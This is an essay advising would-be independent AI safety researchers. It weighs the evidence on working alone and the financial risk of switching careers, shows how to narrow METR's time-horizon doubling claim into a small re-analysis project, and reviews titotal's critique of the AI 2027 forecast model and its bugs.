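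Albert Einstein is a weak counterexample to the sceptics. He did his most famous early work while employed at a patent office, but he had a physics education, and patent clerks whose theories were wrong are mostly forgotten. Wentworth's success is subject to the same selection effect, because people whose independent work came to nothing are less likely to write guides to it.

Hobbhahn gives a less flattering picture of the typical project. A newcomer gets a grant for a plausible idea, runs into obstacles, and cuts the project down to a smaller question that is still too ambitious. As the money runs out, the newcomer publishes an unfinished write-up, gets some polite encouragement and moves on. This is his guess from talking to people, and he offers no count. He thinks some people excel and others get almost nothing out of the experience.

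Wentworth and the sceptics mostly have different kinds of work in mind. His argument is strongest for conceptual research by people who already have technical depth and an unusual idea. It is weaker for experiments that use standard methods, where an experienced colleague can quickly spot a bad comparison or a bug. Independent researchers can still get some supervision by asking an experienced person to read a plan, while joining an institution doesn't guarantee it, since a doctoral student's supervisor may never be available.

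### Small teams and changes of field

Research on science as a whole gives some indirect evidence. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They gave each one a score between −1 and 1, based on how later work cited it. A study's score goes up when later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, because the study has then to some extent replaced that work. Its score goes down when later papers cite both together, because the study has then developed an existing line of research.

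Smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work by this measure, and larger teams to develop existing ideas. Differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the pattern. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises because small teams attract unconventional people.

However, a long reference list tends to lower a paper's score regardless of its content, because the paper is more likely to share a source with the papers that later cite it. Disruptive work can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that small teams' contributions took longer to succeed, if they succeeded at all, which is a problem for someone who needs to show a funder results within six months. A small team of trained scientists with a laboratory is also very different from a newcomer working at home. The study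 supports keeping some research outside large groups, but it can't show that a particular beginner should work alone.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Ryan Hill and co-authors used millions of papers and patents to study what happens when researchers change direction. For papers, they measured the size of a move by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the same author had cited before. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. The penalty for larger moves appeared across fields and career stages, and had grown over five decades.

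Researchers may change direction because their old work is going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues addressed this by studying outside shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew many scientists into an unfamiliar subject at once, and still found a substantial penalty for changing direction. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, since a useful paper by someone new to a field may go unread. The data also exclude many of the people this choice concerns, such as programmers with no earlier papers to compare.

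Still, the finding is a good reason to choose a first question close to what one already knows. A security engineer, for example, would stay closer to their field by testing a company's claim about how well it protects its models than by studying the mathematics of neural networks. Wentworth similarly advised newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack.

### What a failed attempt costs

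In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025), Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist who works on AI for science, models the financial risk of trying to move into AI safety. His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. If the attempt fails, it costs her $25,000, a rate of $50,000 a year.

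The model compares this cost with her gain if she succeeds, which combines the changes in her salary and donations with the good she expects to do in the new job, all expressed in dollars. Future gains count for less than present ones, partly because the job may not last.

Suppose that the new job would be worth $20,000 a year more to Alice than her present one, after allowing for a pay cut. If she discounts the future at a third a year, that is worth $60,000 today. Suppose also that she applies for jobs at a rate of 24 a year. Each application then costs her about $2,080 in savings and lost income ($50,000 divided by 24). She breaks even if her chance of an offer is $2,080 divided by $60,000, or about 3.5% per application. In general,

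break-even chance = (yearly cost × discount rate) ÷ (applications per year × yearly gain).

The next table uses the model's full formula, in which Alice stops spending her savings when she gets an offer and returns to her old job if she has none after six months.

| Chance of an offer per application | Chance of a job within six months | Expected value of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | −$15,500 |
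| 3.5% | 34% | About zero |
| 5% | 45% | +$7,700 |
| 10% | 70% | +$25,600 |

The attempt can therefore be reasonable even if it will probably fail. With a 5% chance per application, Alice will probably end up without a job, but the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk.

The answer depends most on her chance of getting an offer, which is also the number she knows least about. The job's value matters too, since the break-even chance would double to about 7% if the job were worth only $10,000 a year more to her. She can estimate that value by looking up salaries and thinking about how much she values the work, but she can't look up how she compares with the other applicants. MacKinlay complains that career advisers rarely provide the data needed to estimate this. He wants employers to publish how many people apply, get interviews and receive offers for each type of role.

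The model probably makes the attempt look safer than it is. It treats the outcome of each application as independent, although someone who lacks the skills for one job probably lacks them for the next. It assumes Alice can return to her old job, which MacKinlay admits is optimistic. It also leaves out risk aversion, so losing $25,000 counts the same for someone with large savings as for someone with none.

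Alice's contribution also depends on who would have taken the job otherwise. If the runner-up was almost as good, she adds little by being hired. MacKinlay shows that how much she adds depends on how unequal the applicants are. If the best are only somewhat better than the rest, a successful applicant adds about as much as an average one would, however many people apply. If a few are vastly better, being hired from a large pool suggests that Alice may be one of them, and her expected contribution rises with the number of applicants. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a similar calculation, also depends on how replaceable a new hire is, and its default of 30% is "a judgment call, not a derivation of anything".

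MacKinlay also argues that too many people may try. In one of his examples with very unequal talent, the field does best with about 30,000 applicants, but people keep entering until there are more than 400,000. He attributes this to another application costing Alice only about $690 in his units, while the field loses the $18,000 a year she used to donate. But the $690 is for a single application, whereas a six-month attempt includes many applications and loses the field only $9,000 in donations. His appendix connects the two figures by assuming that the chance of success per application is roughly the chance for the whole attempt, so the predicted overcrowding may largely come from that simplification.

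His suggestion that Alice consider donating the $25,000 instead doesn't depend on this part of the model, but it assumes she would give the money to the same cause. One commenter was thinking of moving into AI safety but donated only to animal welfare, so that person is also choosing between two causes.

MacKinlay uses "pivot" to mean applying for jobs at existing organisations, so the model fits people who work alone mainly to become employable. The calculation is different for someone who wants to answer a research question, because a finished study can be useful even if no job follows. If nobody else was going to do the study, the researcher also has little reason to worry about replacing an equally good person. But they may spend the whole six months on the study and have no savings left for a job search.

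The best evidence on the chance of success would be a survey of people who have tried, including those who gave up. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former developer's account of his unsuccessful attempt, recommends looking for a survey with a meaningful sample rather than relying on a single story like his.

### A two-month trial

Without such a survey, the practical way to learn one's chances is to try the work on a small scale. One researcher did this for two months with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. The researcher planned to spend a week or two on an open problem in each of several areas of alignment research, keeping a record of hope and progress.

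During the two-month trial, running experiments took less time than the researcher expected, but deciding what to do next and writing up results took much longer. Working from home in the first month was harder than sharing an office in the second. The researcher enjoyed the freedom and decided to continue, but the next grant application failed, and the researcher signed up to work for a food delivery service to cover the rent.

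A two-month trial is a better test of whether someone likes independent research than of whether they are good at it, because most original findings take longer and enthusiasm is a poor guide to quality. A person learns more from the trial if it ends with something an experienced researcher can judge, such as a replication or a short write-up. Deciding in advance what would count as a reason to stop also helps.

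The trial also has to be cheap. At Alice's rate of spending, two months without income cost about $8,300. Suppose she thinks her chance per application is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Going ahead without more information has an expected value of about $5,000. If she could learn for certain from a trial which figure was right, she would go ahead only if it was 10%, and the expected value would rise to about $12,800. The information is therefore worth at most about $7,800, which is less than two months off work would cost her. A trial in the evenings, during a holiday or on a small grant makes much more sense.

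MacKinlay recommends other easy tests, such as applying for a few jobs before resigning or asking a funder for a career-transition grant. He advises people not to leave their jobs if a major funder refuses them. A refusal is worth taking seriously, but one funder can be wrong. Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while he had a full-time job and children, and at first hoped only to write useful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He wrote about better ones for roughly a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned him down with advice on what was missing. A few months later, another funder who had seen the rejected application offered him a grant. He kept his job throughout, so he lost time but no income because of the refusal.

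## Turning a public claim into a question one person can answer

Public claims about AI risk are often too broad to test. A single sentence may combine a measurement, a forecast and a view about what matters, and no one study could settle all three. Someone working alone has to find a smaller question inside the claim, and can usually do so in this order:

1. Write the claim down exactly.
2. Separate what people can measure from forecasts and value judgements.
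3. Find the part that a modest amount of evidence could change.
4. Search for earlier work.
5. State what result would count against one's own view.
6. Cut the question to the time available.

The claim that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months comes from a chart by METR, a third-party evaluator. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped start advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

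### Writing the claim down

Most of the words in the claim have technical meanings, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The "length" of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it, however long the AI takes. METR usually finds this by paying professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark.

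"Can complete" means that the AI succeeds half the time. METR runs each AI model several times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". People often misread h as the time an AI can work unattended. METR (2026) published a note on such misreadings in January, in which one of the original paper's main authors says that many people also overstate how precise the measurements are.

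The exact claim is then: "Since date D, the longest 50% time horizon of any public AI model on METR's tasks has doubled every N days." The choice of D turns out to matter a great deal. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, its table gave three doubling times for three start dates. The same table put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, or 5.33 hours. If growth continues at a steady rate, the horizon one year later is

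5.33 hours × 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days).

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 | 17.4 times | 93 hours |

The slowest trend leads to a task that takes about two and a half eight-hour days, and the fastest leads to one that takes more than eleven. People could describe any of the three trends as doubling "every few months".

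The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With the middle doubling time, that gives a range of 20 to 84 hours after a year, nearly as wide as the range in the table.

METR also had to correct its method, as it explained in a March 2026 research note (METR, 2026). Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow, so strong models' curves crossed the 50% line too far out. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, the forecasts would fall to about 15, 30 and 74 hours. The correction seems to have had little effect on the trend. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results file on his website, reports that METR's later fit, with 26 models, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

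### Separating measurement from forecast and judgement

The horizons are measurements, and the doubling time summarises how they have grown. The last column of the table is a forecast, because it assumes that growth will continue. Whether such growth would justify slowing AI development is a value judgement. A better statistical analysis of METR's data could change the estimated doubling time, but it can't show that the growth will continue or what governments should do about it.

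People who make this claim often also assume that AI is improving at the same rate in ordinary work. Testing that assumption requires different data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, the agents were therefore still succeeding slightly less than half the time on the two-to-four-hour tasks, although in February METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

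Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The gap is large, but the OpenAI figures cover only seven months at one company, rely on that company's own estimates of success, and show rapid improvement. This may be the most important part of the claim, but it is a poor choice for a small project because a person outside OpenAI can't check the figures.

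### Finding the part that modest evidence could change

Most people working alone could not measure the horizons again. METR says one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. An outsider would also lack most of the tasks, since only 34 of the 228 are public.

The upper end of the scale can't be measured reliably for a different reason, which is that there are too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it lists at eight hours or more, and the rest rely on estimates. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The three forecasts in the table fell due in November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5 came out, and all of them are above 16 hours, so Time Horizon 1.1 couldn't have been used to determine which was right.

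The difference between the three doubling times is a better target for research. The 89-day figure gives the most alarming forecast and is based on the fewest models. METR re-estimated 14 models for the January release. Eleven of them had set a record when they came out, and some of those 11 date from 2023. If the apparent speed-up depends on one or two models, people who plan around it should know, and a researcher can check this without running a new experiment.

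METR publishes its analysis code and the raw results for both versions of its task set. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each row of the results records one attempt, including the AI, the task, how long the task takes a human, and whether the attempt succeeded. This is enough to refit the curves, even though the text of most tasks is secret.

### Searching for earlier work

The search should start with the organisation that made the claim. In its March note, METR tested eleven other ways of fitting the curve and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

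Removing the public tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Anthropic might have trained the model on those tasks, but it denied this when METR asked. METR attributed the drop mainly to five optimisation tasks, a kind of work the model is especially good at, which suggests that a few tasks can change a published estimate by hours.

Outsiders had already raised that problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post by the user shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the earlier version fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most that year. Since the topics were public, a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. One of the METR paper's authors said, in a reply quoted under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that the team had made as few tasks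 as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

Nguyen and Fithian carried out the most thorough outside re-analysis, using all 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. The two statisticians dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, as examiners can estimate a question's difficulty from which students get it right. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

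To check their method, they hid some groups of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their estimates did better than the baseline on all 12 measures. The improvement was mostly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the methods gave nearly the same results. They did not challenge the exponential growth.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, interpreted the new data as growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It noted that METR's first hint of a speed-up, in 2025, rested on six data points. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the latest acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. Nguyen and Fithian list several statistical critiques from forums and newsletters, including an argument that the data aren't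 enough to distinguish between different growth curves.

This search rules out several projects. METR has covered the choice of curve, Nguyen and Fithian have covered the link between human time and difficulty, and another post asking whether growth is exponential would probably repeat an old argument. The search also suggests a new question, which is how much Nguyen and Fithian's method changes the slope of the trend since 2024. Their method most affects AIs from the GPT-4 era, and some of those are the first points on that trend, so moving them changes the slope.

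### Saying what would count against one's own view

Before running the analysis, a researcher should write down what result would count against their own view. Someone who believes in the speed-up might write, "If leaving out one model pushes the doubling time since 2024 above 131 days, I will stop quoting 89 days." A sceptic might write, "If the doubling time stays below 110 days whichever model I leave out, I will accept that no single model is responsible for the speed-up." The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome answer.

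Such a commitment is weaker when the data are public, because the researcher has probably seen METR's chart and can guess how the analysis will come out. A forecast about models that don't exist yet is a stricter test.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best AI time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Because she had published the numbers, readers could see how much her view had changed and why. They could also see that the evidence was weak, since the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and its lower end was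 no higher than METR's January estimate for the model before it.

### Cutting the question to the time available

Here is a question that one person could answer in about two weeks:

*In METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, how much does the doubling time since the start of 2024 change when each record-setting model is left out in turn, and when the start date moves by three months?*

The researcher takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, plots it against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. The researcher first checks whether this matches METR's figure for the same models and version of the data. If it doesn't, the researcher has misunderstood something or found an error, and has to work out which before going on. The researcher then repeats the fit with one model left out or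 a different start date. These calculations are short, so most of the two weeks will go on checking and writing.

With two months and some training in statistics, the researcher could re-estimate the horizons from the individual attempts, using Nguyen and Fithian's method, and fit the trend again. That would show whether the apparent speed-up depends on METR's assumption about difficulty. If the researcher had only a weekend, it would be better to drop the start dates and leave out one model at a time.

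Even a clear answer would be limited. Every horizon comes from the same tasks, so leaving out models doesn't test whether the tasks are unusual. The choice of tasks may well matter more than the choice of models. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The answer also couldn't show why growth sped up, whether it will last, or whether AI is improving as fast at work that a computer can't score.

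The data set is also getting old. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, AI models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Anyone starting now should check whether METR has released the new results, and should name the data version in the question.

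### Five kinds of small project

The same claim could lead to very different projects, depending on the researcher's skills and money.

| Kind of project | Main cost | Main skill | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Time, and fees if the study ran AI models | Following someone else's method closely | The result differs and nobody can tell why |
| Re-analysis of published data | Time | Statistics and programming | Trying analyses until one looks striking |
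| Small experiment on a model | Model fees or hardware | Experimental design and programming | Too few cases, or a result that depends on one prompt |
| Tracking documents or company promises | Regular hours over months or years | Careful reading and consistent rules | The rules drift or the updates stop |
| Conceptual argument | Time for reading and writing | Knowledge of earlier arguments | No evidence could show that it is wrong |

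A replication repeats a study to see whether its result holds. It is a good first project because the original supplies the method and a number to compare against. But small differences in set-up can change the result. When METR moved to new evaluation software and reran the earlier tasks, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The intervals overlapped widely, so much of this may be noise. An outsider who got 6.0 minutes where METR had published 9.2 could easily have announced a failed replication. Old models can also become unavailable, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its earlier version.

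Re-analysis is usually the easiest way to produce a new result, if the data are available. A LessWrong user had an AI model redraw a different METR chart, one that tracks Anthropic's models on an index of capability. The post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), argues that a sudden jump with one family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the points quite well. This is a reasonable alternative to METR's reading. But Anthropic had not allowed METR to share most of the data behind the chart, so dprkay could do little more than compare lines by eye.

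An experiment can answer questions that nobody has collected data on. A researcher could take some of METR's public tasks, make the instructions vaguer, and see how much a model's success rate drops. The researcher would need only API access, which means paying a company to send text to its model over the internet. The tasks have to be hard enough, though. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts on four of the five public optimisation tasks, and a newer model might pass nearly every task with either set of instructions. Running a few tasks first would be a cheap way to check.

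Tracking suits careful readers who don't program. For a company's promise, the researcher records the exact wording, the date, and what would count as keeping it, then saves a copy of the page in case the company edits it. For METR's claim, the researcher publishes a list of forecasts, each with the measurement that will decide it. Each forecast must be precise enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Cotra's 24 hours by the end of 2026 meets that standard, but "Horizons will keep growing fast" doesn't. A tracker is worth little if its author stops after three months, so it's better to choose five promises and keep checking them than to start with fifty and give up.

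Conceptual work takes the fewest resources and is the hardest to do well. It is most useful when it ends in a test that someone could run. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. He acknowledges that METR's researchers had already listed many of the differences between their tasks and real ones, such as the lack of interaction with other agents. His criticism of the human sample adds more, because it identifies a specific weakness that someone could fix by timing more people.

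### Signs of a badly chosen question

The worst questions are those where no result would change anyone's mind. "Is METR's chart misleading?" is an example, because people who disagree about it mostly disagree about what the chart is for. A researcher can quickly check a question by imagining two opposite results and naming someone who would act differently depending on which was true. The results also have to differ by enough to matter. Hardly anyone would change a plan on learning that the doubling time is 95 days instead of 89, but 180 days would undermine many forecasts.

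Some good questions need data that the researcher can't get. For example, it is important to know whether METR's trend holds for research inside AI companies, but only the companies have the records. People often discover that they can't get the data only after weeks of reading, because they trusted a paper's statement that its data are "available". They can avoid this delay by downloading the file and reproducing one published number on the first day.

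Other questions already have answers. Someone who spent a month testing how the choice of curve affects Opus 4.6's horizon would mostly repeat METR's March note. That may still be worth doing to learn the methods or to check METR's work, provided the researcher calls it a replication.

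## What small projects that answered public claims did and found

Two widely shared publications from 2025 prompted individuals to check their claims. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years, and many readers took it as a warning that dangerous AI might be close. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, reported that the best "reasoning" models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. Sceptics took this as evidence that current AI can't really reason. A physicist re-examined the forecast behind AI 2027 in their spare time, and an employee of a grantmaking organisation responded to Apple's paper with a joke that many people took seriously. Both found real mistakes but also made some.

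### The forecast behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025, and nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. The story follows AI month by month until it automates the economy. Whether it kills everyone depends on what governments do. The group published five research appendices and the code for its simulations alongside the story.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the simulations. The name is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise, and who mentions no funding. titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, partly through a YouTube video with millions of views. titotal posted the critique on 19 June, two to three months after the scenario came out.

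The critique covers only one appendix, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast's code was only about 300 lines, so one person could read all of it. titotal turned the forecasters' verbal description into equations, plotted the curves using the forecasters' best guesses, and compared the results with METR's data and the forecasters' own statements about the past. Before publishing, titotal asked Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, to check the draft for factual errors.

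The simpler of the forecast's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, but uses the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. Lifland assumed that an AI would be a superhuman coder once its horizon reached 10 years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put the threshold at 1.5 months. The simulation projects the horizon's growth until it reaches the threshold, then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.

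The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to "exponential" growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and "superexponential" growth, in which they assumed each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal's main objection is to the superexponential curve.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, the next doubling takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. If T is the first doubling time and r is 0.9, then the time needed for n doublings is

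T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T ÷ (1 − r). With the forecasters' numbers this is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore fits an infinite number of doublings into less than four years. Solving the same equation for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^−6.58,

where the exponent is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 0.9. The next table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth from the same starting point, taking a working year as 2,000 hours.

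| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After 45 months the formula stops making sense. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the answer was a complex number with a negative real part. Titotal acknowledged that the curve could still be used over a shorter period, because the simulation stops when the horizon reaches the threshold. But the curve is an unusual choice and would need good evidence to support it.

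The starting horizon does not appear in T ÷ (1 − r), so it does not affect when the curve reaches infinity. The Reddit user mambo-12345 had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. On the curve above, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity.

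The change did affect the other half of the simulations, which assumed ordinary exponential growth. There, the lower starting point adds nearly 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at the original pace. This is presumably why the median date in mambo-12345's test moved to 2035. The test revealed a strange property of one curve, but the forecast as a whole did depend on the data.

The forecasters replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They accept the algebra but argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By their reasoning, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be on a much earlier and slower part of the same curve. Its next doubling would take about 16 years, and its horizon would not reach infinity for about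 163 years.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. The forecast is very sensitive to that figure. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 56 months with a reduction of 8%, 45 months with 10%, and 30 months with 15%. The April version of the model used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland added a range of values in an update published shortly before the critique.

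### Why growth might speed up

The forecasters' original appendix gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal pointed out that this suggests the opposite. If companies held older models longer before releasing them, the real gaps between generations were wider than the gaps between release dates, and progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The appendix also cited METR's finding that growth had recently sped up, which the forecasters now agree is weak evidence.

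By December they had developed two better arguments. The first assumes an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon. If it can be built with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must go from finite to infinite along the way, which exponential growth can't do. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon means anything, since it would refer to a task that takes a person forever. The forecasters reply that the AI only has to complete every task people can do, at a high enough success rate.

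Even if the forecasters are right about this, the argument doesn't establish when growth starts to speed up or by how much. They concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, although they think this is unlikely.

Their second argument is that long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills should get better at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. This is plausible but hard to quantify. Lifland tried by first estimating how difficult successive doublings would be, and only then looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that it speeds up too early, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

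In response to titotal's main objection, the forecasters explained their assumption of superexponential growth better, but they concluded that they should have given it more weight than their original 45%.

titotal also showed how little the data can settle. Two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's results almost equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for ignoring some of the data points. The arrival dates for a superhuman coder ranged from the middle of 2026 to never. METR had only 11 data points at the time, so a model with six or more adjustable numbers could have produced almost any answer. The forecasters said they agreed with this section and that it would have suited their own blog. It is probably the most lasting part of the critique,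 because it would still hold if their code had contained no bugs.

### The bugs

titotal found the most consequential bug by running the model backwards. The simulations assume that AI speeds up AI research, in the "exponential" runs as well as the others. A multiplier measures the effect. In Lifland's settings it starts at about 1.1, meaning that research goes 10% faster than it would without AI, and reaches 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives.

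When titotal extended the model's research-speed multiplier into the past, it fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. The model also implied that research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. titotal blamed a badly chosen equation. The forecasters investigated and found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended.

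The code raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal ratios, so its value halfway through a simulation was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the equal ratios only to the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so the halfway value should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The published model assumed far too much help from AI in the middle years. Correcting this error alone delayed the model's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months.

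After the correction, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, while the exponential curve did worse on the three earliest models. The forecasters admit the improved match was partly luck. They had never run the model backwards before publishing it, and say they would have caught the bug if they had.

The authors preferred the second forecasting method, which began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. titotal searched the code and found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. It instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the 80% range that the fit produced. The forecasters said they had adjusted the fit by judgement and agreed that their write-up wasn't fully clear about this. They also agreed that the step had little point, blamed this largely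 on a lack of time, and left the step out of their next model.

A graph on the AI 2027 website had problems too. It looked like the model's output, but the forecasters had drawn it separately to give a rough idea. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out METR's two earliest models, which would have made the curve look worse. Well after the critique, the forecasters discovered that faulty code had produced the curve. They apologised, but argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker. The graph's curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if they had plotted the real model.

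titotal made mistakes as well. An early version of the critique called the treatment of RE-Bench a falsehood because the write-up seemed to omit the typed-in dates. The dates were in a table that titotal had missed, and titotal apologised. The critique still contains a slip about the 10% rule. It puts the jump from one-month to two-month tasks at 60% easier than the jump from one-day to two-day tasks. There are about five doublings between a day and a month, and 0.9⁵ is 0.59, so the later jump would take about 59% as long, which makes it only 41% easier. None of the main objections depends on either error.

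### What changed in the forecast

The forecasters first replied in a comment on the post, writing that the critique would not significantly move their overall median. They later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. They paid titotal $500 from a bounty they had offered for useful criticism, and paid the same to another critic, Peter Johnson.

According to AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the corrections together moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Measured from the scenario's publication, the predicted wait nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. Nine of the 27 extra months came from the multiplier bug. The rest came from other improvements that Johnson and titotal had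 suggested and a few of the forecasters' own.

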